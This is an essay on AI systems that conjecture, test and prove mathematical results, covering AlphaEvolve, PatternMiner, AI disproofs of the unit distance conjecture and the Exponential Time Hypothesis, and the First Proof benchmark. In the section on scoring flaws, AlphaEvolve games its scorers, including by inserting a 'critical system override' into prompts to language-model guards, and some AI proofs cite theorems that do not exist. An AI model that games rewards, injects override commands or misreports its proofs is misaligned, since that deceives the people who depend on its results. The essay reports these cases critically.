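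Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz began in the 1980s, looked for inequalities between properties of graphs, which are networks of dots and lines. It later used a filter called the Dalmatian heuristic, which kept a new inequality only if it held for every stored graph and, for at least one of them, gave a sharper bound than every inequality already on the list. This removed repetitions and weaker versions. One of Graffiti's early conjectures was that the average distance between two dots is never more than the largest number of dots with no lines between them. Fan Chung, a leading mathematician, found the conjecture worth working on and proved it in 1988.

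The Ramanujan Machine, published in 2021, searches for formulas for constants such as π and e. It computes both sides of each candidate formula to many digits and keeps the formula if they agree. It found, for example, that e/(e − 2) equals 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − 4/(8 − …)))). Davies and colleagues credited Graffiti with useful research conjectures but doubted that its method would carry over to other fields. They considered the Ramanujan Machine's method general but thought it had not yet produced anything mathematically valuable.

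### The knot theorem of 2021

Davies and colleagues, a team of mathematicians and Google DeepMind researchers, used machine learning to help people form conjectures. Their best-known result concerns knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same when the loop is bent but not cut. Some invariants are algebraic, including an integer called the signature. Others are geometric and come from measuring the curved space around the knot. The team suspected an undiscovered relation between the two kinds.

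They trained a neural network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On knots not used in training, its predictions were correct 78% of the time, compared with 25% for a simple baseline, and were never off by more than 2. They then calculated how sensitive the network's error was to small changes in each input, and found that almost all the useful information was in the quantities λ and μ, which describe the surface of a tube around the knot. Roughly, λ is the displacement on this surface after going once along the knot, and μ, a complex number, is the displacement after going once around it.

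The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ),

where K is the knot and Re means the real part of a complex number. The slope is zero if the two displacements are at right angles, and it grows as they become more skewed. It turned out to be close to twice the signature, σ(K). Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the example of a knot with λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.28 + 0.51i. Its slope is −18.6, and twice its signature is −16.

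The first conjecture was that the gap is at most proportional to the volume of the space around the knot, plus a constant:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂.

The conjecture agreed with several large datasets. The team then built nearly 36,000 unusual knots from braids to try to disprove it, and found counterexamples. A theorem in the knot paper shows why such knots exist. Giving q full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction lowers the slope by 9q and twice the signature by 8q, apart from a bounded error, so the gap between them grows by about q. But the volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists one adds, so no choice of constants can cover all these knots.

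The corrected theorem has another geometric quantity, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space contains very short closed paths:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³.

Heavy twisting creates a short path, which makes the right-hand side larger, so the bound still holds. Judging from the data, c = 0.3 may be enough. Davies and colleagues also proved a version that needs only the volume, after a correction for each short path that links the knot an odd number of times. The theorem implies, among other results, a new lower bound on the complexity of surfaces in four-dimensional space that have the knot as their edge.

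Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, set out who or what did each part:

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing about 12 geometric invariants | mathematicians |
| Computing data for 2.7 million knots | specialized software without AI |
| Showing that the geometry predicts the signature | neural network |
| Narrowing the inputs to λ and μ | analysis of the network |
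| Defining the natural slope | mathematicians |
| Finding that the slope is about twice the signature | plot and linear fit |
| Stating the first inequality | mathematicians |
| Looking for counterexamples | mathematicians, with software |
| Correcting the inequality and proving it | mathematicians |

Davis argues that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough, because only three of a dozen inputs mattered and their relation to the signature is simple. That is plausible, but he didn't test it. He also notes that everybody involved had an incentive to play up the role of AI. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) takes a more favourable view and compares the theorem to the four colour theorem, which established that computers could help prove things. Both views are consistent with what happened. The network's results indicated where to look for a relation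 that experts in the field had missed, and people formed the conjectures.

Davis accepts that machine learning contributed more to the team's other result. It concerns the combinatorial invariance conjecture, the claim that one can compute certain polynomials from the shape of a network alone. The analysis identified a type of connection that the mathematicians had not expected to matter, which led them to propose a new formula.

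### Agents that propose conjectures

*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) automated much of what people did in 2021. A language model starts from a broad question, generates data with mathematical software, trains a small model on the data and looks for a pattern inside that model. It then writes a conjecture, searches for counterexamples and uses any it finds to revise the conjecture. At any point it can also try to prove the current version.

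Zeng and colleagues gave the system five problems from a survey that Richard Stanley published in 2000. For four, it produced results the researchers could not find in the literature, and it also proved two recent conjectures by other mathematicians. For the fifth, it only recovered known bounds and found a numerical pattern. It did not answer Stanley's original questions in full. Stanley had asked, for example, what certain non-negative numbers count, and the system found a faster way to compute some of them but not what they count.

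The researchers redirected the search at one important point. The system was studying a test that examines only some of the dimensions involved to detect when certain geometric counts are zero. It kept finding zeros that the test could detect only by using five dimensions, then six, then seven. The researchers told it to look for a construction that works for every size. It then proved that no fixed number of dimensions is always enough, which is a much better result than another example that needs eight.

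PatternMiner also provides some evidence on Davis's complaint. Two agents received the same predictions from a trained network and had to write a general mathematical rule. One also saw how the predictions changed when the researchers altered parts of the network. Its rule worked on 214 of 249 new pairs of examples, against 174 for the other agent's. Looking inside the network seems to have helped, though this is only one comparison.

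*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that develop a conjecture together with partial arguments for or against it. Each argument comes with its assumptions, what it establishes and what is still missing. The system accepts a conjecture only if the arguments cover a substantial part of the route to a proof or refutation and leave one to three precise gaps. Long and colleagues built 100 problems this way and assessed them with blinded reviews and automated provers that tried to prove or refute them. They report that the problems remain challenging for current provers. This is good evidence that the problems are not trivial, but the claim about π would pass the same test.

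Other systems rely on an AI reviewer to judge whether a conjecture is worthwhile. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026) has the reviewer score interest, ambition and the need for new methods from 1 to 3. An ambition score of 1 means a routine exercise and 3 means a major open problem. *Moonshine* (2026) describes an agent that formed a "Neural Jacobian Conjecture" for a class of neural networks by analogy with the Jacobian conjecture on polynomial maps.

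*LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) points out that when systems search for constructions on a large scale, they optimize mathematical objects, not the choice of problem.

### Training a conjecturer and a prover together

Some developers generate conjectures mainly to train provers. LeanConjecturer describes the best-known example, the Self-play Theorem Prover of 2025, in which a single language model acts as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer proposes statements that the prover can barely prove, because the prover learns nothing from statements that are too easy or too hard to prove. Successful proofs become training data for the prover, and the conjecturer learns from the results how hard its next proposals should be.

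*CompassPlay* (2026) compares several ways to reward the conjecturer. A simple reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the prover succeeds, so a statement proved once in eight attempts earns 0.875. *CompassPlay*'s own reward is high when training on the conjecture would change the prover in the same direction as training on the verified proof of a related target theorem. The paper measures success by how many of 3,323 target theorems the prover eventually solves. It does not score conjectures on how interesting they are, and has no reason to if the aim is only to train a prover.

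That aim can conflict with producing good mathematics. LeanConjecturer reports that its conjecturer tends to collapse onto a few topics even when it starts from varied material. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) notes that the conjecturer tends to produce artificially complicated theorems that are not fundamental, and proposes a measure of diversity to counter this. It also proves that, under certain assumptions about how theorems connect, a conjecturer that moves at random between neighbouring theorems is enough for the number of proved theorems to grow exponentially. But that number doesn't measure the theorems' importance, since the program that printed variations on n² + n would also score well.

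Systems that both conjecture and prove sometimes find worthwhile statements. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reports that one such system rediscovered a research-level theorem by conjecturing and proving in a loop. The theorem's worth was clear because people had already published it, but someone would have to judge whether a new statement was worthwhile.

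### Can a machine learn which questions matter?

The mathematician writing in Nautilus thinks that finding the right question is beyond current AI, and gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics behind faster MRI scans. An image with a million pixels seems to require a million measurements, but most images are compressible, meaning that in a suitable description only a small fraction of the numbers matter. In the mid-2000s, researchers including Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao proved that a scanner can reconstruct such an image from far fewer measurements. The mathematician thinks AI might have sped up this work but would not have come up with the question behind it.

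Nobody can test this claim directly, because today's models have read about compressed sensing, but the history makes the question look less mysterious. In 2004 Candès tried a standard method on a badly incomplete test image and expected a modest improvement. The reconstruction was perfect, and he wanted to know why. An AI agent that runs experiments can also come across an unexpectedly good result. In PatternMiner's records, unexplained examples prompted a new or revised conjecture 13 times. It is much less clear whether an agent would recognize which anomaly deserves years of work.

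In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) measured part of this judgement. He trained a simple statistical model to distinguish results that mathematicians had singled out, for instance as the main theorems of a Mathlib file, from ordinary ones. He also asked a language model to rate each result's significance. The figures below show how often each method ranked a singled-out result above an ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%.

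| Results that people singled out | Statistical model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Main theorems of Mathlib files | 78% | 76% |
| Theorems on curated lists | 83% | 81% |
| Theorems that have a name | 83% | 77% |
| Results stated in a paper's introduction | 53% | 67% |
| Results that later papers cite | 57% | 59% |
| Main definitions of Mathlib files | 61% | 55% |

The high figures in the first three rows show that much of mathematical taste is predictable. Taste is also largely shared, since a single set of weights preserved 91% to 99% of the model's predictive power for each group that had singled out theorems. Separate weights for algebra, probability and other subfields didn't improve its predictions. The model gave higher scores to theorems whose proofs were long relative to their statements, especially when the proofs drew on several fields.

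This also makes the result hard to apply to conjectures, because a conjecture has no proof to measure. In the first three rows, the statistical model was given the proofs, while the language model was given only the statements. In the fourth row, the statistical model was also given only the statements, and it did little better than guessing. The language model's 76% to 81% is more encouraging, but Gangloff found that it has learned which results people teach and list as landmarks, and a new conjecture isn't among them.

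Two harder tests come closer to what a researcher does. In one, a method had to pick out the real theorem from a group of close variants, such as special cases and weaker versions. The language model did this 45% of the time, against 26% for guessing. The statistical model got 33%, against 21% for guessing, after Gangloff removed clues from the surrounding text. The other test, in the last row of the table, concerned definitions, which people value for what they make possible. Gangloff found that the form of a definition does not predict its later use. Learned judgement is therefore weakest on definitions, which is where it would be most useful if progress depends on inventing the right concept.

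Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues instead that AI may suggest promising questions but does not determine what mathematicians should find interesting or deep. This is true, but a system that predicts their judgement well could still choose questions for them. It is easier to test King's claim that people are better at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. PatternMiner's logs give this some support. The most common pattern in them, with 17 cases, was switching to another question in search of a more fruitful one. The system did this five times on the problem that yielded no new theorem.

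Perhaps none of this matters much yet, because mathematics may already have more good questions than it can answer. Stanley's 26-year-old survey was still a good source of problems. Acuaviva and Acuaviva got their five problems from only three people, one of them an author. Another group had about 4,000 open problems ready to give to a single prover.

Zeng and colleagues nevertheless expect "conjecture scarcity" to matter more as proofs become abundant. They may be right in the long run, since provers will presumably settle the easier open problems first, and those that remain may need new concepts. For now, there is little sign of a shortage. A mathematician with a strong prover and a list of good open problems can start work without waiting for AI to generate better ones.

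## Testing conjectures and finding counterexamples

A mathematician who has chosen a conjecture still has to decide whether to try to prove or disprove it. The wrong choice can waste years, because a false statement cannot be proved.

In 1640 Pierre de Fermat was studying the numbers 2¹ + 1, 2² + 1, 2⁴ + 1, 2⁸ + 1 and 2¹⁶ + 1 (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537), which are all prime. He conjectured that doubling the exponent always gives another prime, and he kept looking for a proof. In 1732 Euler found that the next number, 2³² + 1 = 4,294,967,297, is 641 × 6,700,417. Checking this takes a single multiplication, and it disproves the conjecture. Nobody has found another prime of this form since.

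### Evolving programs that build examples

Computers are good at this kind of testing if a counterexample is one object that they can build and check. Suppose somebody wants a network of 50 dots with as many lines as possible, but with no triangles and no loops of four lines. The usual method starts from a random network, adds or removes a line at a time and keeps the changes that raise the score. It often gets stuck at a mediocre network that no single change improves. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe a method that changes programs instead of networks:

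1. A person writes a scoring program, which here counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for every forbidden triangle or loop.
2. The person supplies a simple program that builds some network.
3. A language model writes many slightly different versions of this program.
4. The scoring program runs each version and scores the network it builds.
5. The language model receives some of the best versions and varies those, and the cycle repeats.

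The best network in this example has 175 lines and a very regular structure, so a short program can describe it. An irregular network usually has no short description, so searching among programs favours regular ones. The language model's mistakes do little harm, because the search discards programs that score badly.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, worked this way. Its best-known result generalizes a question about the card game Set. Each of the 81 cards has four features with three possible values, and three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496. FunSearch found one with 512. Moradifam gives this as an example of an AI producing objects that a program can check.

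AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, appeared in 2025. FunSearch changed one function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from a small language model. AlphaEvolve changes whole files of several hundred lines, uses stronger models and needs only thousands of suggestions. Its programs usually search for an object instead of building it directly, and each gets, say, 100 seconds to improve the best one found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials. AlphaEvolve can also look for a program that works for every size of a problem, scoring each program by its average over many sizes.

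### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from the literature, some of them already solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems (34%), matched it for 36 (54%) and fell short on the other 8 (12%). Some of the known results are already optimal, so a match may be the best possible outcome. The researchers mostly chose problems that a program could score, so these shares are weak evidence about mathematics in general.

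Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have needed a few months to obtain any one of the results, while his team, often working outside its own fields, needed a day or two with AlphaEvolve. If a few months means 60 working days, that is at least 30 times faster. In one case, an earlier team had placed 110 points on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three formed an isosceles triangle. They suspected that 112 was possible but couldn't find an arrangement after months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after the researchers suggested what symmetry to expect.

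A search can also find something nobody was looking for. Geordie Williamson and four other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for large values of a quantity that measures how complicated the relation between two permutations is. Overnight, it produced a program that simplified to about five lines whenever the number of permuted items was a power of two. The mathematicians worked out why and found that the permutations formed enormous hypercubes, which people had overlooked for 50 years. Williamson told Quanta Magazine that he can now do in 20 minutes an experiment that would have taken him two weeks, although most of these experiments don't work.

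### Flaws in the scoring

This kind of search optimizes a score, which may not measure what people intended. Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance. The first scoring program treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. Terence Tao recounts in *math discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices in almost the same place, so the program counted their distances as equal. After the researchers penalized short sides, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, which were already known, but none with four.

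Another problem asks for the largest sofa that fits around a corner in a corridor. A program that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments would allow it to pass through the wall between checks. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the known best sofa. It also found a three-dimensional sofa for a corridor with two turns. Its volume is at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

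Language models make especially weak scorers. In one experiment, cheap language models played three guards in a logic puzzle, each with its own rule about when to lie, and AlphaEvolve had to write questions that would reveal which door hid $110. It soon found a logically perfect strategy, but this earned only $83 on average because the models playing the guards mishandled the convoluted questions. Later questions included a "critical system override" that ordered the guard to tell the truth. These earned $110 every time without solving the puzzle. A system that relies on an AI reviewer to judge its conjectures could go wrong in the same way.

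Faster searching shifts some of the work of testing to writing careful scoring programs, which takes people time. Georgiev and colleagues put the average preparation time at up to a few hours per problem, which is still much less than months of searching by hand.

### When a search finds nothing

AlphaEvolve did not disprove any major conjecture. For example, Erdős and András Gyárfás asked whether a network in which every dot has at least three lines must contain a loop whose length is a power of two. Georgiev and colleagues searched networks of up to 40 dots for a counterexample and found none. Tao thinks AlphaEvolve may have failed in such cases because the conjectures are true, or because it tried only the obvious constructions, which people had already tried without reporting it.

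A failed search for a counterexample is stronger evidence for a conjecture if the search was more likely to find one had the conjecture been false. Suppose a mathematician is 80% sure of a conjecture and thinks the search has a 30% chance of finding a counterexample if the conjecture is false. If the search fails, she should be about 85% sure, because 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.85. If that chance were 90%, a failed search should make her about 98% sure.

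In at least one case, AlphaEvolve's failure to find a better example correctly suggested that there was none. Erdős asked how large a set of numbers from 1 to N can be if multiplying any two of them, or any one by itself, and adding 1 always gives a multiple of a square larger than 1. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 work, since 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is a multiple of 25, and they make up about 4% of all numbers. AlphaEvolve easily found this set but no larger one. Shortly before Georgiev and colleagues finished their paper, someone proved that no larger set exists once N is large enough.

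Tao expects such searches to become a routine "sanity check" on new conjectures. A search might have caught Das's false bound on the number of twin primes, which already fails at x = 13. In a statement published by Google DeepMind (2026), which built AlphaEvolve, Tao says that quick tests for counterexamples improve mathematicians' intuition about inequalities and make rigorous proofs easier to find.

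### Twenty-two million small questions

Testing can also start from a complete list of statements instead of a conjecture. In 2024 Tao started the Equational Theories Project, which studied laws for an operation that combines two elements into one, as multiplication does. One such law is the commutative law, x·y = y·x. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, asked whether each of the 4,694 simplest laws implies each of the others, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

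A single operation table can show that one algebraic law doesn't imply another. For example, the commutative law, x·y = y·x, doesn't imply the associative law, (x·y)·z = x·(y·z). In rock, paper, scissors, let x·y be the winner, or x itself if both players choose the same. This operation is commutative but not associative, because (rock·paper)·scissors is paper·scissors, which is scissors, while rock·(paper·scissors) is rock·scissors, which is rock.

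Searches through small tables and automated theorem provers of an older kind settled well over 99% of the questions within weeks. Language models contributed little. Some of the remaining questions were hard because no finite table could answer them. Participants gave two of the laws the names Asterix and Obelix:

- Asterix: x = y·(x·(y·x))
- Obelix: x = (y·x)·(y·(y·x))

In a finite table, Asterix implies Obelix. Under Asterix, every x is y times something, so row y of the table contains every element. The row has only as many places as there are elements, so it contains each one exactly once. Let z = y·x. Applying Asterix to z gives y·(z·(y·z)) = z = y·x. Since row y has no repeats, z·(y·z) = x, which is Obelix.

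The argument fails for infinite tables, because an infinite row can contain every element and still have repeats. A computer could search finite tables forever without finding a counterexample, but an infinite one exists. Participants built such infinite tables step by step, following rules that ensured they could always add more entries without breaking the law.

Bolan and colleagues report that people and programs together settled every question, checked all the proofs in Lean, and discovered several new constructions. Few of the 22 million answers matter individually, but the project is useful evidence of how the work divides. Automated methods that needed little computing settled nearly all the questions, and the small remainder needed new ideas.

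### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a large square grid gives almost 2n, because each inner point has four neighbours at distance 1. Each point well inside that grid also has 16 points at distance √65, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so shrinking a very large grid until √65 becomes 1 gives almost 8n pairs. For larger grids, Erdős chose distances that give each inner point more neighbours, so the number of pairs per point rises without limit, though extremely slowly.

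Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of n points does much better. Precisely, for every fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs would be less than n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3). Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof, but he always believed the conjecture. According to Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, most people who worked on it probably tried to prove it. Bloom is one of the nine mathematicians who discuss the problem in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

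An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, with no human help after it received the problem. A search like AlphaEvolve's would have had difficulty here, because the conjecture concerns what happens as n grows, and disproving it requires an infinite family of point arrangements rather than a single one.

The model's construction builds on Erdős's grid, which works because some primes split into two factors if one allows i, the square root of −1. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5. This is the point (3/5, 4/5) in the plane, which is at distance 1 from the origin. Each further prime that splits, such as 13 or 17, gives another choice of factors, and so more directions in which two points can be 1 apart. But larger primes require a larger grid, which cancels most of the gain.

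The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. In a suitable sequence of larger and larger systems, a fixed prime splits into more and more factors, and the number of directions grows exponentially. Each number in such a system has f coordinates, each a point in a plane, and f grows along the sequence. Some numbers have length 1 in every coordinate, so adding one of them to a point moves it by exactly 1 in each of the f planes. The construction takes all the points in a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in a plane with many pairs exactly 1 apart.

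To see why this is enough, suppose the region contains 100^f points and 110^f such pairs. If n is the number of points, the number of pairs is about n^1.02, whatever f is. The conjecture rules out an exponent that stays above 1 as the sets grow. In most sequences of number systems, the points thin out so fast that this advantage disappears. The model used special sequences in which they thin out slowly enough to preserve it. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to obtain such sequences in the 1960s.

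The gain is tiny. In one explicit version, Alon and colleagues obtain an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With that exponent, the number of points, n, would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the guaranteed number of pairs reached 2n. Computer experiments with a few hundred points could not have revealed an effect this small. A follow-up paper, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), appeared the same month.

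### Checking and simplifying the disproof

Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof, because he knew the theory behind these sequences of number systems. He was soon convinced, and he and the eight others then published a simpler version. The model's proof had to control how many different primes split, but Will Sawin noticed that a single prime (101 in their example) is enough if one uses high powers of its factors.

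The simplified proof is only a few pages long and requires algebraic number theory from a first graduate course. Victor Wang thinks a somewhat longer argument would have been harder to verify, because people would have been less willing to spend time on the details. Melanie Matchett Wood found that the model's paper did not properly cite earlier work with closely related ideas. She also warns that one success doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof.

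Bloom expects number theorists to look for similar constructions elsewhere in geometry. He adds that some people in the field may be disappointed, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have required new geometric tools, and the disproof provides none. Sawin found serious obstacles to using the method on two related problems, the unit distance problem in three dimensions and the question of how few different distances n points can have.

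### Why people missed it

Most of the ideas in the disproof were already in the literature. Bloom thinks people missed it because finding it required a good mathematician to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory. Suppose that 500 mathematicians had worked on the problem, and that each of the last three conditions held for one in ten of those who met the previous ones. The expected number who met all four would be 0.5. These figures are invented, but they show that hundreds of mathematicians can work on a famous problem with few or none of them meeting all the conditions.

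Mathematicians also had a good reason to give up on other number systems. Sawin explains that the natural generalization of Erdős's grid picks one number system and takes more and more points from it. Every system gives essentially the same bound, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman did try to build a counterexample from a sequence of systems, but he limited their size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail.

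Wood believes that if the same experts had set out to find a counterexample a month earlier, and had spent as much time on it as they spent on the model's proof, they would have succeeded. Nobody can test this, and success looks easier in hindsight. But without the claimed proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble those experts. Timothy Gowers makes a similar point by asking how many hints an expert would have needed. The first would have been "Look for a counterexample". Although the only options were to prove or disprove the conjecture, this hint would have helped him much more than a coin toss, because he had thought a little about the problem and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

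In one experiment, AlphaEvolve did much better after researchers told it that a better result was possible. It was trying to build certain small sets of points in a finite grid of q² points. Without hints, its sets left out only about q log q of the points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, without explaining how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets, and eventually found one that left out about that many.

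### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A wrong belief may also have held back computer science. The problem called 3-SAT is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition involves at most three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every choice of values takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. With better algorithms, each extra variable multiplies the work by only about 1.3. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that this factor can't go below some number greater than 1.

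On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI says the model found the proof on 16 October and the proof passed a Lean check the next day. The claimed algorithm also counts the solutions, which is generally harder than deciding whether one exists. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, but one that still refutes the hypothesis.

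Hours later Anthropic published its own disproof. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), the company says an internal Claude model found the central algorithm without human input, also on 16 October. Neither algorithm makes 3-SAT faster to solve in practice.

Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Many of them prove that some other problem has no fast algorithm if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is disproved, these theorems remain correct but no longer give any reason to think that the other problems are hard. By contrast, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make the theorems that assume it unconditional.

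At the end of October, the claimed disproof had a machine-checked proof, but no outside expert had confirmed it. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT were organizing a review but stressed that their involvement was not a certification. Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology expected the proof to survive, but noted that people still had to check that the Lean statement matched the paper's. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model's output on this problem so that experts could start working through it.

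Williams had long doubted the hypothesis, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. In an interview reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, he discusses a stronger version, which he also believes is false. His attempts to refute that version all failed, but studying the failures helped him solve several other problems. He says he hardly cares whether it is true, because assuming it is false gives him good ideas.

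The unit distance conjecture had been stated precisely for decades, and the tools to disprove it existed, but almost everybody was trying to prove it. If the new disproofs hold, most experts also expected the wrong answer on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Arul Shankar, who read the record of the OpenAI model's reasoning on unit distances, reports that most of its effort went into looking for a counterexample. A mathematician with a year to work on a conjecture usually has to choose between proving and disproving it, but an automated prover can try both with about twice the computation.

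## Proving a stated result: how automated provers work and score

How a prover uses that computation depends mainly on whether it writes proofs in Lean, which checks every attempt, or in ordinary prose, which a reader has to check.

### Searching for a formal proof

A Lean proof usually consists of commands called tactics, and after each one Lean shows what is left to prove. The proof that two odd numbers have an even sum takes three:

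```
theorem odd_add_odd (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, rfl⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, rfl⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by ring⟩
```

The first two tactics replace m with 2a + 1 and n with 2b + 1. The third gives a + b + 1 as half the sum and leaves the algebra to a standard routine called ring.

The hard part is choosing the next tactic. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which attempted the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned this by practice:

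1. A language model translated about a million problems from prose into Lean, often in many versions, which gave some 80 million statements.
2. A neural network looked at what was left to prove, suggested tactics and estimated how many more steps the proof would take.
3. A search program tried the suggestions and concentrated on the branches that looked closest to a complete proof.
4. Lean checked every finished proof or disproof.
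5. The network trained on the successes, which improved its suggestions, and the cycle started again.

This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat what earned a reward. Here the system earns a reward only when Lean accepts its proof, so it doesn't learn to repeat plausible mistakes. Many of the translations did not match the original problems, but that did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement to prove or disprove.

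When a problem was especially hard, AlphaProof generated many variants of it, such as special cases, and trained on those before returning to the original. It solved three of the olympiad's six problems after people had translated them into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems.

This design fails when the library lacks a definition or theorem the prover needs. Nobody can state a problem in Lean until its objects are defined there. The proof may also rely on a standard theorem that is missing from Mathlib. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the prover then has to recreate that theorem, which may take more work than the new argument. A failed search therefore doesn't show whether the prover was missing the idea for the proof or only background material from the library.

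In many newer provers, a general language model writes a whole Lean file, reads the error messages and tries again, rather than searching tactic by tactic as earlier provers did.

### Writing and criticizing informal proofs

Aletheia, another Google DeepMind system, uses the Gemini Deep Think model to write proofs in prose. A generator writes a proof and a verifier checks it for errors. A reviser fixes small errors and the verifier checks the new version, but if the errors are serious, the generator starts again. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a proof or the system reaches its limit on attempts. Separating the roles helps because a model often finds errors in a finished argument that it missed while writing it. Aletheia can also search the web to check whether a cited theorem exists.

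Such a system can work in any field that has a literature, but it is only as reliable as its verifier. The typical failure is a proof with a plausible gap. In one test, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed to prove that a certain random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. At the key step, it cited a theorem as if it held at every point, but the theorem holds only at almost every point. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, who report the test in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

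Their referees found that the failed AI-written proofs often gave routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, for instance by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that did not contain the claimed result. In the worst case, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

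### The first First Proof round

Measuring a success rate requires a list of problems fixed in advance, because companies announce the problems their systems solve and seldom mention the others. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each one with a proof of at most five pages, but they kept the proofs private for about a week while anyone could try the questions. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that presents the questions, describes them as a test of the last and best-specified stage of research, when the question and the framework are already understood.

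In their own trials, the organizers used public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the models produced confidently worded proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review.

Companies reported better results with internal systems. OpenAI first said that at least six of its ten attempts were probably correct, but later withdrew its claim on problem 2, leaving five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that people sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, asked the model to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. Google DeepMind reported that Aletheia solved six problems correctly and gave no answer to the other four, though DeepMind's experts disagreed about one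 of the six solutions.

Nobody formally graded the submissions. Harvard Mathematics Department's *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai* reports that the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and sometimes could not tell how much of the work AI had done on its own. Costs can't be compared either, because participants ran their own tests without common rules. The round gives some evidence that internal systems were ahead of public ones, but extra attempts and human selection also contributed to the difference between two correct proofs and five or six.

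### The second round

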